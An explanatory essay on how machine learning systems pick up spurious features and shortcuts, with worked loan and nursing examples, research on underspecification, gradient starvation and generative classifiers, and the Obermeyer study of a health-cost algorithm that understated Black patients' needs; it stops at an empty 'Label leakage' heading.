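# Choosing training signals so that a learning system acquires the intended concept and not a spurious one

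## What training data tell a learning system, and what they leave open

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples instead of receiving it from a programmer. A bank that wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay can supply a thousand old applications, each with a note of how the loan ended. A training procedure then adjusts the program until its answers agree with the notes. Nobody has to write down what a bad loan looks like. This is much of the method's appeal, because for many tasks, such as recognising a face, nobody could write down the rule.

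More than one rule can fit the same training data. Some of these rules rely on a feature that only happened to accompany the intended concept, and they fail when the two no longer occur together. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from across the field, including image classifiers that recognised cows on pasture but missed them on beaches because the classifiers relied on the grass.

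The *intended concept* is the property in the world that the designers want the system to detect or act on, which in that case is the cow. The *training signal* is anything in training that indicates what counts as right, such as labels, rewards, people's preferences between two answers, demonstrations or instructions. Designers steer a system towards the intended concept mainly by choosing the training signal, but an ordinary signal provides surprisingly little information about that concept.

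### Empirical risk minimisation

Training starts from a set of $n$ examples. Each example pairs an input $x_i$ (the contents of an application form, say, or the pixels of a photograph) with a label $y_i$ (defaulted or repaid; cow or no cow). The model, written $f_\theta$, is a formula that turns an input into an answer, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, of which a large neural network has billions. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far an answer lies from the label, with zero for a perfect answer and larger values for worse ones. Ordinary training looks for the numbers that make the average loss as small as possible:

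$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is *empirical risk minimisation*. "Risk" is the statistical term for expected loss, and "empirical" means that the loss is averaged over the available examples rather than the whole world. Developers usually set some examples aside at random before training and test the finished model on them, to check that it has not just memorised the answers to its training examples.

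The formula includes the inputs, the labels and the size of the error, but not the reason an example carries its label. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that a model learning to separate waterbirds from landbirds receives images and labels but no information about what makes a bird one or the other. The model can lower its average loss by using any feature that helps predict the label, even one that has nothing to do with birds.

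### A thousand loans

In an invented example, a bank holds records of 1,000 past loans, of which 500 defaulted, meaning that the borrower stopped paying. The bank wants a system that recognises a debt burden the borrower cannot carry. No column in the records contains this intended concept, but the records do show which loans defaulted, so the bank uses default as the label. A measurable quantity that stands in for the intended concept is a *proxy*. Designers use one when they pick a label, and a system uses one when it bases its answers on a feature that is only correlated with the concept. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that the bank's proxy is perfect, so that loans defaulted exactly when the burden was too heavy.

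The system receives two facts about each loan. The first is a reading of the applicant's debt burden, heavy or light, calculated from their stated income and debts. This reading is noisy and matches the outcome 90% of the time. The second is the channel, which is whether the application came through a broker or directly from the borrower. Of the 500 loans that defaulted, 475 came through a broker, and of the 500 that borrowers repaid, 475 came directly. So the channel matches the outcome in 950 loans and contradicts it in 50.

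The channel is a *spurious feature*, one that correlates with the label in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. For example, one careless brokerage may have supplied most of the bank's customers in those years. A rule that relies on a spurious feature and scores well in training is a *shortcut*. The 50 loans where channel and outcome disagree are *counterexamples* to the shortcut based on channel. The system could learn either of two simple rules. The broker rule predicts default whenever a broker sent the application, and the burden rule predicts default whenever the reading is heavy.

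| Group | Loans | Broker rule correct | Burden rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker, defaulted | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Direct, repaid | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Broker, repaid | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Direct, defaulted | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All loans | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |

Each of the first four rows is a *group*, meaning the examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature. A system can have high average accuracy and still do badly on small groups. The broker rule rejects every sound borrower who came through a broker and accepts every failing one who applied directly, yet its overall accuracy is five points higher than the burden rule's. Researchers therefore also report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any group. Here it is 0% for the broker rule and 90% for the burden rule. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical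 Ambiguity Sets* (2025), for example, computes accuracy for each group and reports the minimum beside the average.

The bank's records don't show that the 50 counterexamples are the instructive ones. A *marker* would show this. A marker is any information attached to an example that shows which feature matters or which one to ignore, such as a group label on each loan or a note on the file that the channel is irrelevant. The formula above does not use markers, and most datasets have none.

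The same pattern appears with photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way fitted every training image, including the counterexamples, and reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% in its worst group. When the researchers stopped training early, before the network could fit the exceptions one by one, average accuracy fell to 93.8% and worst-group accuracy to 6.7%, so the network was following very nearly the broker rule.

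### Why the best predictor keeps the shortcut

It is natural to hope that a system with access to both facts would weigh them and come out somewhere sensible. In the loan table it does weigh them, and the channel still wins. Take an applicant who came through a broker and whose burden reading is light. The two facts point in opposite directions. Half of all loans defaulted, so neither outcome starts with an advantage, and within each outcome the reading errs independently of the channel, which allows the probabilities to be multiplied. Among defaulted loans, 95% came through a broker and 10% have a wrongly light reading. Among repaid loans, 5% came through a broker and 90% have a light reading. The odds of default are therefore

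$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.05 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.095}{0.045} \approx 2.1$$

to 1, or a probability of about 68%. The most accurate prediction is default. The mirror case, a direct application with a heavy reading, comes out at 2.1 to 1 the other way. Counting loans gives the same answer. The two facts disagree in about 140 of the 1,000, and the channel is right in 95 of those and the burden reading in 45, so a system that sided with the reading would make 50 more mistakes.

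The burden reading affects how confident the combined predictor is. When a broker's application also has a heavy reading, the odds of default rise to 171 to 1. But the reading never reverses a decision. The best possible predictor gives the same yes or no as the broker rule on every application, so it has the same 0% in the two small groups.

More data of the same kind would not help, since a million loans in the same proportions give the same odds. Designers can change the odds by changing the proportions. The usual test on set-aside loans would not reveal the problem either, because those loans come from the same records and the broker rule scores about 95% on them too. The problem appears at a new branch where the channel has no bearing on default. There the broker rule is right half the time, while the burden rule is still right 90% of the time. Models tend to rely on a spurious feature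 when the relevant one is noisier, which Steinmann and colleagues list among the common reasons for shortcuts. Neural networks also favour features that are easy to learn, which is a separate reason they may adopt shortcuts.

### Spurious for whom

Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the designers want and where they mean to use the system, neither of which can be determined from the records. If the bank only wants to forecast next month's defaults at the same branches, with the same brokers, a feature with 95% accuracy is a good feature.

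Machine learning researchers call correlations spurious for different reasons. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviews 287 publications, very few of which relied on a formal causal definition. In 44% of the publications, researchers called a correlation spurious because it would fail on new data, in 36% because it was not relevant to the task, and in 28% because it did harm. A smaller number of publications appealed to what a human would use, and some gave more than one reason. The broker's channel is spurious by the first three criteria, but a correlation can meet some criteria and not others. For example, a correlation may hold everywhere and still be one that the designers do not want the system to use.

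It is difficult to define a spurious correlation without referring to the designers' intentions. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) requires that a spurious attribute be non-predictive of the label and occur with more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues reply that a perfect correlation can also be spurious, and they define a spurious correlation as one between the target and any feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. By that definition, a designer who wanted to classify birds by habitat would have to count the background as relevant and the plumage as spurious. This definition seems better for the present purpose because it covers perfect correlations, which are the worst case since they leave no counterexamples.

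They also distinguish spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that arise from how the data were collected. Waterbirds really do spend more time near water, which is an example of the first kind. An example of the second is a photographer's signature that appears only on the photographs of waterbirds. The correlation involving the broker's channel could be of either kind. A larger sample from other banks will show the same pattern if brokers everywhere attract overstretched borrowers, but the pattern may well disappear if it comes from one bank's files.

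### When the data do not choose

The data in the loan table favour the shortcut, but training can also go wrong when the data favour neither rule. Without the 50 counterexamples, and with exact burden readings, both rules would score 100% on the remaining 950 loans, so the average loss would give no reason to prefer either.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this condition its current name in machine learning. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on set-aside data from the same source. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers from which training starts, then determine which predictor it returns. They distinguish this from structural failure, the situation in the loan table, where the most accurate predictor has to use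 the spurious feature. Their example of structural failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the photograph, so a predictor that ignored the ink would have scored worse. Repeated training runs should show the same defect under structural failure, whereas under underspecification they should differ from one another outside the training data.

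In epidemic forecasting, models that fit the early data equally well can make very different predictions. In the standard textbook model, a disease has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$, and early in an outbreak the number of infections grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts reveal only that difference. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ per day and $D = 10$ days grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data and found parameter pairs that matched the observations equally well but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The starting value of $D$ in the fitting procedure determined the forecast.

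They then tested full-sized systems. They trained 50 copies of a common image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies performed almost identically on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. The team also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are (fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset). All the resulting versions did about equally well on the task, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and actual US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.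 Training on the task therefore did not determine how closely a model followed gender stereotypes about occupations.

When several rules fit the training data, the system's design can determine which one it learns. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Shape and position each separated the two classes, as did the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network's design led it to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A network designed to treat all parts of an image alike could not have learned to use position. No inspection of the training pictures would have revealed which rule the researchers intended.

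Animals also learn spurious cues. Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, was celebrated for tapping out answers to sums. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that, in trials with blinders, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Hans had learned to stop tapping when questioners jerked their heads slightly upward, which they did unknowingly when the count was right.

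### Sentence patterns in language models

Training data can leave ambiguity even when they are as varied as the text language models learn from. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found a shortcut in such text that is hard to notice by reading it. Texts on one subject tend to reuse the same sequences of parts of speech, so a model can rely on the sequence instead of the subject. One model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning.

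To test the suspicion in a controlled experiment, the team built 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia and gave each subject area its own sentence pattern. They kept the wording neutral (in effect, "is related to") so that it would not reveal the subject. Then they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on these examples. With the subject's own pattern, the models completed 90–94% of the facts correctly. With a pattern borrowed from another subject, accuracy on the same kind of fact fell to between 40% and 56%. When the team replaced key words with their opposites but kept the subject's own pattern, accuracy stayed at 90% or above. Memorising pairs such as Paris and France cannot explain these results, because the models would then have still completed the facts correctly when the pattern changed. The pattern played the same role as the broker in the loan table,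 and the training set contained no counterexamples.

The effect is somewhat weaker than the nonsense question about Paris suggests. In the controlled experiment, putting random words in the right grammatical slots reduced accuracy to 13–24% even within the subject, so the models still relied partly on meaning. The largest of the three models was much more accurate than the smallest on paraphrases within the subject (84% against 53%), but its accuracy fell by 34 points when the paraphrase came from another subject.

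Evidence from models tested as released is weaker. On a task of judging the sentiment of short messages, with key words replaced by synonyms, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 fell from 85% to 48% when the prompt used a sentence pattern on which it had not already succeeded, and OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o result speculative because they could confirm only for OLMo-2 that the relevant dataset was used in training. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, so it is unknown whether those steps reduce the effect of the sentence pattern.

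## Why training favours the easier feature

The bank's system relied on the broker partly because its reading of the debt burden was noisy, but a network can adopt a shortcut even when it reads the intended feature exactly. With an exact reading, the burden rule would have had the lowest average loss. But training approaches that minimum in small steps, and the early steps mostly teach the model whichever feature is easier to use.

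### How the gradient runs out

Gradient descent starts from small weights and repeatedly changes each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For two classes, the usual choice is the logistic loss. Write the label $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$, and let the model's score $f_\theta(x)$ be positive when it predicts $+1$. The product $m = y f_\theta(x)$, called the *margin*, is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. The loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and that example pushes the weights in the direction

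$$-\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\; y\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. It is 0.5 at the start, about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and about 0.0025 at a margin of 6. An example the model already gets right with confidence therefore hardly changes the weights, whichever feature produced the right answer.

An invented case with 100 training examples, each with two features, shows the effect. The intended feature always has the same sign as the label but is faint, with values of $\pm 0.1$. The spurious feature has values of $\pm 1$ and matches the label's sign in 95 examples. The model's score is a weighted sum of the two features. Faintness stands in for difficulty because a faint feature needs a larger change in its weight to contribute the same amount to the score. Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate, which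 scales each step, is 1.

The first step adds 0.005 to every margin through the intended feature, but it adds ninety times as much, 0.45, to the margins of the 95 typical examples through the spurious feature. As those margins grow, the typical examples contribute less to the gradient on the spurious weight, while the five counterexamples contribute more in the opposite direction. The two contributions nearly cancel when the spurious feature adds about $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ to the score.

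| Step | Wrong-answer probability, typical examples | Wrong-answer probability, counterexamples | Average over all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 5% | 94% | 0.09 |
| 2,400 | 3% | 50% | 0.05 |

The quantity in the last column determines how fast the intended feature's weight grows, and it falls by four fifths within a hundred steps. The model would classify all 100 examples correctly after one step if the spurious feature were absent, but with that feature present it needs about 2,400 steps to classify the counterexamples correctly. If there were no counterexamples, the intended feature would contribute exactly one hundredth as much to the score as the spurious one, however long training went on.

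Large networks can also remove the remaining loss without learning the intended feature, by memorising a few counterexamples from their incidental details. The Waterbirds network, which fitted even its counterexamples, seems to have done this.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Researchers named this behaviour before they had proofs of it. *Simplicity bias* means that neural networks tend to prefer simple features to more complex and more informative ones. *Gradient starvation* is the process in the table above, in which early reliance on an easy feature uses up the gradient the network needs to learn a harder one. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) associates the first with a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues and the second with a 2021 paper by Pezeshki and colleagues.

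The two accounts are compatible, since one describes a preference and the other a mechanism that could produce it. But neither explains what makes a feature simple, or whether the preference comes from neural networks themselves or from the way people usually train them. Later work has made progress on both questions and has also proved the order in which one kind of network learns features.

### A proof for a small network

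LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a problem where the intended concept is harder to learn than the spurious one. Each input is a list of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two values differ and $-1$ if they agree, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. Neither value alone is informative about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third value is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. The remaining values are random noise.

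The network has two layers. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on only if it is positive. The second layer computes a weighted sum of the results. Four first-layer units are enough to compute XOR. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers together, estimating the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step.

The theorem assumes that counterexamples are rare enough and the starting weights small enough. Suppose the network trains for roughly as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature. Then, as $d$ grows, its accuracy tends to 100% on typical examples and to 0% on counterexamples. The network therefore follows the third value almost completely, even though it could have learned a perfect rule.

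The proof also separates the spurious feature's head start from the later suppression of the XOR feature. At first, both features grow geometrically and nothing suppresses the XOR feature. But a unit receives a consistent push towards the third value from the beginning, whereas it receives a push towards XOR only on inputs where the first two values decide whether the unit is active. The initial push towards XOR is smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. Suppression begins in the second stage, which takes up most of training. By then the margins on typical examples are large, and the XOR feature's growth shrinks exponentially as they increase. Gradient starvation describes this second stage well, but it doesn't explain the spurious feature's head start.

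The main gap in the proof is that $\lambda$ has to shrink towards zero as $d$ grows, faster than $1/\log d$. For a fixed share of counterexamples, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealised calculation for a single unit. In simulations with $d = 100$ and ten units, XOR did overtake the spurious feature when the share was large enough, with several units picking it up around step 500. In the idealised case the spurious feature settles at the same kind of balance as in the numerical example, after which the XOR feature grows at the rate

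$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This gives 0.28 when 5% of examples are counterexamples, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. The intended feature therefore takes longer to become dominant when counterexamples are rarer, but it eventually does as long as there are some.

Even then the network retained the spurious feature. Some units computed XOR and others still tracked the third value, which helps explain why retraining only the last layer can work. The proof also assumes two layers, inputs of $\pm 1$, a single spurious feature and new examples at every step. The last assumption rules out memorisation, so the theorem does not cover one of the ways real networks stop learning.

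### What makes a feature easy

Another approach is to examine which features the finished model relies on, regardless of the order in which it learned them. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, did this for linear regression, where the solution has an exact formula. Their inputs have an intended part, such as a boat, and a spurious part, such as the blue background. The label depends only on the intended part, plus noise.

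To measure spurious reliance, they take a picture of, say, a boat, replace the boat with an object from an unrelated picture, keep the background, and record the model's output. Reliance is the covariance between that output and the original picture's label. A model that ignores backgrounds scores zero, because the background is the only part of the altered picture that carries information about the boat.

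Without regularisation, and with more examples than input values, least squares recovers the true weights plus an error that comes only from the label noise, so reliance on the spurious feature is zero on average. This contrasts with the earlier results and shows that a correlation in the data is not enough to make every learner depend on it.

Reliance on a spurious feature appears when designers add a penalty on large weights, which they commonly do to improve accuracy on new data. The penalty favours features that produce a large output from small weights, as simple spurious features do. Bombari and Mondelli call a feature simple when most of its variation lies along a few directions (in technical terms, when its covariance matrix has a large top eigenvalue). A uniformly blue background is simple in this sense because its pixels change together. When they processed the backgrounds of 10,000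 photographs of boats and trucks to spread the variation more evenly, reliance fell. Reliance also depends on how closely the background is correlated with the object. It disappears under a very strong penalty, but only because all the model's outputs shrink towards zero.

The penalty creates a conflict between ordinary accuracy and independence from the spurious feature. When data is plentiful and the intended features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the penalty that minimises ordinary test loss falls in a range where the model relies on the spurious feature, and relies on it more as the penalty increases. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out data from the same source as the training data will therefore choose a model that uses the spurious feature, because it improves predictions on that data.

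Model size can have the same effect as a penalty. To study it, Bombari and Mondelli used a *random features* model, a network whose first layer stays fixed at random values while training adjusts only the second. When the number of random features $p$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$, the model makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with penalty

$$\tilde\kappa = \frac{2d}{n}\,\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{p}\,\frac{\kappa}{\mu_1^2}$$

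where $2d$ is the number of input values, $\kappa$ is the penalty the designers chose, and $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the function each unit applies. The first term remains when $\kappa$ is zero, so a very large model behaves as if it had a penalty that nobody added. That term does not contain $p$, which means that enlarging an already huge model adds nothing to it. The choice of unit does matter. With one common function the hidden penalty was about 0.05 and the model relied on the spurious feature, whereas with a nearly linear function it was about 0.005 and reliance almost vanished.

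Unlike the XOR theorem, this analysis explains why a simple spurious feature is attractive even after training has finished. It is less informative about deep networks, because their first layers also learn.

### Is the objective at fault?

Ordinary classifiers learn the probability of a label given an input, and this objective may be why they favour the easier feature. *Generative classifiers* instead learn the probability of an input given each label, then choose the label under which the input is most probable, after allowing for how common each label is. A generative model of waterbird photographs has to account for the bird as well as the water, so learning only the background is not enough.

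Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared the two approaches on five standard benchmarks. They built the image classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures, and the text classifier from a language model that predicts each word from the label and the preceding words. They trained all the networks from scratch and chose settings by ordinary validation accuracy, without using knowledge of the spurious features. In the table, the harder test for Camelyon is accuracy at a hospital absent from training. For the satellite images, it is accuracy in a later period, in the region with the lowest accuracy. For the other benchmarks, it is worst-group accuracy.

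| Benchmark | Ordinary test: standard / generative | Harder test: standard / generative |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 96.8% | 32.2% / 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% / 91.2% | 50.5% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% / 98.3% | 78.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% / 62.8% | 27.5% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% / 79.8% | 53.3% / 61.4% |

The models in the image comparisons differed in architecture and size as well as objective. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest standard network had 26 million, although Li and colleagues found that larger standard networks did no better. Their cleanest test used CivilComments, where they trained the same architecture with both objectives. The generative objective raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%. Part of that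 gain reflects a weak baseline, because a standard classifier with a different architecture reached 53.3%. Adding a general text-prediction task to the standard objective made no difference, so the benefit did not come simply from learning more about text.

The gradients matched the predictions of the starvation account. In the standard classifier, the gradient on typical comments soon vanished, while the gradient on the minority group started high and later decayed. In the generative classifier, the two gradients stayed similar and rose slightly over training.

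A generative classifier still relies most on whichever feature agrees with the label most consistently, and this may not be the intended one. In simulated data with a reliable intended feature, Li and colleagues found that a simple generative method put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples. When they made the intended feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the standard one on both ordinary and minority examples. A generative classifier would not help the bank either, because the loan odds already came from the generative rule. It also needs more computation, because it has to evaluate each input once for every possible label, and diffusion models need many passes for each label.

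Changing the learning rate alone can make a network rely less on shortcuts, which suggests that the standard objective does not make them inevitable. Barsbey and colleagues kept that objective and varied the learning rate. In one of their datasets, Colored MNIST, the task is to recognise handwritten digits, and colour matches the digit in 97.5% of the training images. They trained each network until it classified every training image correctly, then tested it on images where colour was unrelated to the digit. Higher rates generally gave better results, up to the point where training became unstable. Across the range of rates, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image network, varied from 68.3% to 91.5%, and that of the larger ResNet-50 from 55.7% to 86.4%.

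The proposed explanation begins with the same early stage as before, in which the network relies on the spurious feature and gets the counterexamples wrong. A large learning rate makes its scores grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong on these examples. The logistic loss on a wrong answer grows in proportion to the score, while the loss on a right answer shrinks exponentially. In the numerical example above, the five counterexamples account for about 75% of the total loss at the balance point, and doubling all the scores would raise this to 99%. A large learning rate thus gives counterexamples more influence without anyone having to label them. In support of this, Barsbey and colleagues measured the share of each batch's loss that came from counterexamples and found that the highest share reached during training correlated strongly with final accuracy.

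How much the learning rate helps varies a great deal. On a dataset that pairs digits with photographs of objects, a plain fully connected network scored between 35.2% and 35.4% at every rate tested, though the range of rates was narrow. For a pretrained transformer on CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2%. Other training choices can also help. On Colored MNIST with ResNet-18, the best setting of a penalty on squared weights reached 89.7%, against 71.7% for the worst, and a loss function that emphasises difficult examples reached 91.8%. The penalty result shows that this kind of penalty can reduce reliance on a shortcut in deep networks, so the regression analysis should not be applied to them directly.

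The standard objective therefore contributes to the problem but does not make it inevitable. Networks trained on the same examples with the same loss can differ by more than 20 points in performance once the spurious feature stops being useful, so a default training run is a poor guide to what a network can learn from the data. However, a high learning rate can only amplify the effect of counterexamples already in the training set. If colour matched the digit in every training image, a network that relied on colour would make no confident mistakes for large steps to correct.

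## Choosing the label that stands for the concept

In the loan table, loans defaulted exactly when the debt burden was too heavy, so a system that predicted the label perfectly would also have learned the concept. Real labels seldom match the concept this closely, and when they don't, better training only makes the system better at predicting the wrong quantity. More examples don't help, because they have the same faulty label.

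### Random and systematic label errors

Write $y^*$ for the intended concept, $\tilde y$ for the label and $e$ for the difference between them, so that $\tilde y = y^* + e$. If the loss is the squared distance between prediction and label, the best possible predictor outputs the average label for each input $x$:

$$E[\tilde y \mid x] = E[y^* \mid x] + E[e \mid x]$$

Random typing mistakes in the labels average out to zero, so with enough data they do little harm. An error of the same size in everyone's label shifts all the predictions equally and leaves the ranking of people unchanged. But if the error depends on the input, the predictor reproduces it along with the concept.

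Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many hours of home nursing each patient needs per month. Its records show only the hours each patient received. Patients in town receive what they need on average, while rural patients receive five hours too few because nurses have to travel far to reach them.

| Patients | Hours needed | Average label error | Best prediction of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
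| Town, severe illness | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Town, moderate illness | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Rural, severe illness | 12 | −5 | 7 |
| Rural, moderate illness | 8 | −5 | 3 |

The system ranks severely ill rural patients below moderately ill patients in town. As with the broker rule, a test on set-aside records would not reveal the mistake. The bank's records at least contained 50 counterexamples to that rule, but here the labels consistently support the wrong ranking.

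*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines *label bias* as a systematic mismatch between the concept and the label that differs between populations. Nobody can detect it from the data alone, because it depends on what the designers wanted to predict. The label may measure the wrong thing, such as cost instead of need, or measure the right thing badly. For example, hospital coders assign diagnosis codes mainly for billing, and *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that these codes often overstate or understate illness.

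### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are limited, so they use commercial software to find candidates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had access to its inputs, scores and the label it was trained to predict, which outside researchers rarely get.

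The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

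The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score. The software worked well when judged by cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the software did not work well as a measure of health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker.

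Cost understated the needs of Black patients, who generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' behaviour. Leaving out race did not prevent the disparity, because the algorithm could predict the lower spending from its other inputs.

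Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. To measure the disparity, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%. That often-quoted figure comes from the simulation, not from a new label. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year being predicted, which no model would have as input when making its predictions.

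To test the effect of the label, the team trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The middle columns of the table give the percentage of each outcome that occurred among the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
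|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. It also identified almost as much avoidable cost, so the hospital would have given up little of its hoped-for savings. Doctors' judgement did much less to correct the disparity. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band.

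The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer were working on a future version of the product.

In 2020, Congress asked a federal agency to review health algorithms based on race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. A review limited to algorithms that take race as an input would miss this algorithm.

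### Removing inputs when the label cannot change

Sometimes designers have no better label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that they can then do better by withholding information from the model. Suppose a model predicts the label from inputs $X$, and let $\Delta$ be the change in its prediction when it also receives an input $Z$. Their theorem says that the average squared error, measured against the concept, changes by

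$$E[\Delta^2] - 2\,E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta, y^* \mid X)\big]$$

The first term is a penalty that arises whenever the new input changes any prediction. The second term offsets this penalty only if, among cases with the same $X$, the predictions change in the same direction as the concept. More information generally helps if the label differs from the concept only by independent noise, but it can do harm if the label has a systematic error.

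In the nursing example, need doesn't depend on location among equally ill patients, so the second term is zero. With equal numbers of patients in the four rows, a system without access to location would predict 9.5 hours for severe illness and 5.5 for moderate illness. Both predictions are 2.5 hours too low, but their ranking is correct. The average squared error falls from 12.5 to 6.25.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then tried this on synthetic records, which Obermeyer's team had released in place of the real ones to protect patients' privacy. They trained one cost model on all 150 inputs and another on 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients. This result qualifies the advice in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*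 (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) to concentrate on the label and not on the inputs. The label is still the better place to start, but the choice of inputs also matters when the label is wrong.

It is hard to know which inputs to remove. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included sinusitis, accidental injury and colon cancer screening. These have little to do with strokes but are common among people who use a lot of health care, so they are natural candidates for removal. The choice is less clear for an input such as neighbourhood. Police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods than in others, so a neighbourhood can predict arrest without predicting crime. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated the unobserved offences, the model without neighbourhood did better under some assumptions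 about crime and worse under others, and it was impossible to tell from the arrest records which assumption was right.

### Label leakage

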